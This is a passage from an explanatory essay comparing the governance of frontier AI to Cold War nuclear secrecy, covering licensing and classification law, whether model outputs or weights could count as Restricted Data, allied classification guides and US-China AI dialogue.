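|---|---|---|
| What the government controls | Findings and papers | Weights and hosted access |
| Likely view of the courts | Presumed unconstitutional | Probably acceptable with procedural safeguards |
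| What the government must show | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage | At most, a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule |
| Main difficulty | Finding strong enough evidence of danger | Updating the standards quickly enough |

The safeguards include clear standards, prompt decisions and access to the courts, and the government must justify any refusal. Mark and Scher expect judges to be more willing to accept a future danger as grounds for licensing than for censorship. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher consider both licensing and classification sound policies, and Scher works at MIRI, so they don't raise these legal problems out of opposition to regulation.

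The June 2026 order falls far short of either policy, since under it the government only asks companies for early access. Stronger legislation would be hard to pass. After the November elections, Wiblin counted 56 Democrats in the next Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. He thinks an AI bill could probably reach 60 with Republican support. But President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

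Legally, therefore, the analogy fails only in part. Without new legislation and much stronger evidence, the United States cannot make AI research secret from the moment it exists. But when developers decide what to release, they can still use the tests that nuclear officials used.

### Models that may already hold nuclear secrets

The government may already have some power over models that reveal too much about nuclear weapons, if Zhang and Henderson are right that a model's answers can be Restricted Data. They point out that in 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and that the government classified his design.

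Open weights might also be Restricted Data if they contained such information and users could retrieve it. If a developer hosts the model and can block the dangerous answers, perhaps only those answers would be Restricted Data. On this view, a developer could break the law by publishing weights that it could legally keep on its own computers.

The Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States. Zhang and Henderson think a court might readily find that a developer had reason to believe this, especially if the developer had publicly warned that its models were approaching dangerous abilities. This would give developers an unfortunate incentive to protect themselves by testing less or publishing fewer warnings.

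No court has decided whether the Act applies to models in this way. It is also unclear who would settle a model's status in practice, since only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify privately generated information. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set thresholds and tell developers how to test for them. Even if their reading is correct, the Act covers only nuclear information, so it gives the government no similar power over research on biology or cyberattacks.

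### Allies and rivals

The United States sent its declassification guide to Britain and Canada, and both countries adopted it. Officials from the three governments first met to discuss classification in November 1947, and the Atomic Energy Commission issued a revised guide the following March.

The arrangement survived a serious loss of trust. In February 1950 the Commission learned that Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the Manhattan Project on the British team, was a Soviet spy. This was a major reason the United States and Britain sharply reduced the technical information they exchanged. But the three governments could still agree on what to keep from everyone else without telling each other everything, and they kept meeting about classification. By April 1953 they had held six meetings.

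AI developers have no comparable guide. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* criticises letting a handful of powerful companies write their own standards. Companies cooperate more closely in computer security, where organisations in the same industry share threat warnings. Security teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol, which labels information red, amber, green or white according to how widely the recipient may share it. AI companies could use similar labels for dangerous findings without revealing how they train their models. Hersman wants a national "fusion center" for AI threats.

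Agreement between countries will be harder. American and Chinese officials met in September 2026 to discuss a communication channel for AI concerns, as Galetti (2026) reports in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*. After President Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, according to Axios. The channel may help the two governments respond to an accident, but it does not govern what companies in either country may publish.

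Once the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons, they worked together during the Cold War to limit how many other countries got them. That is somewhat encouraging for AI, since the American and Chinese governments may similarly want to keep the most dangerous models away from criminals. But several Chinese companies compete by publishing their models' weights, so a joint limit would hurt them more than it would hurt American companies that already keep theirs private.

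AI developers have no shared guide to what can be released, but the nuclear allies had to create theirs too, so this does not defeat the analogy. Until AI developers have one, though, any of them can undo the others' restraint by publishing what they withheld. A promise not to publish weights would be easier to check than many promises about nuclear weapons, because publication is public and inspectors could test the released model without entering a laboratory. But by the time they found a violation, people around the world could already have copies.
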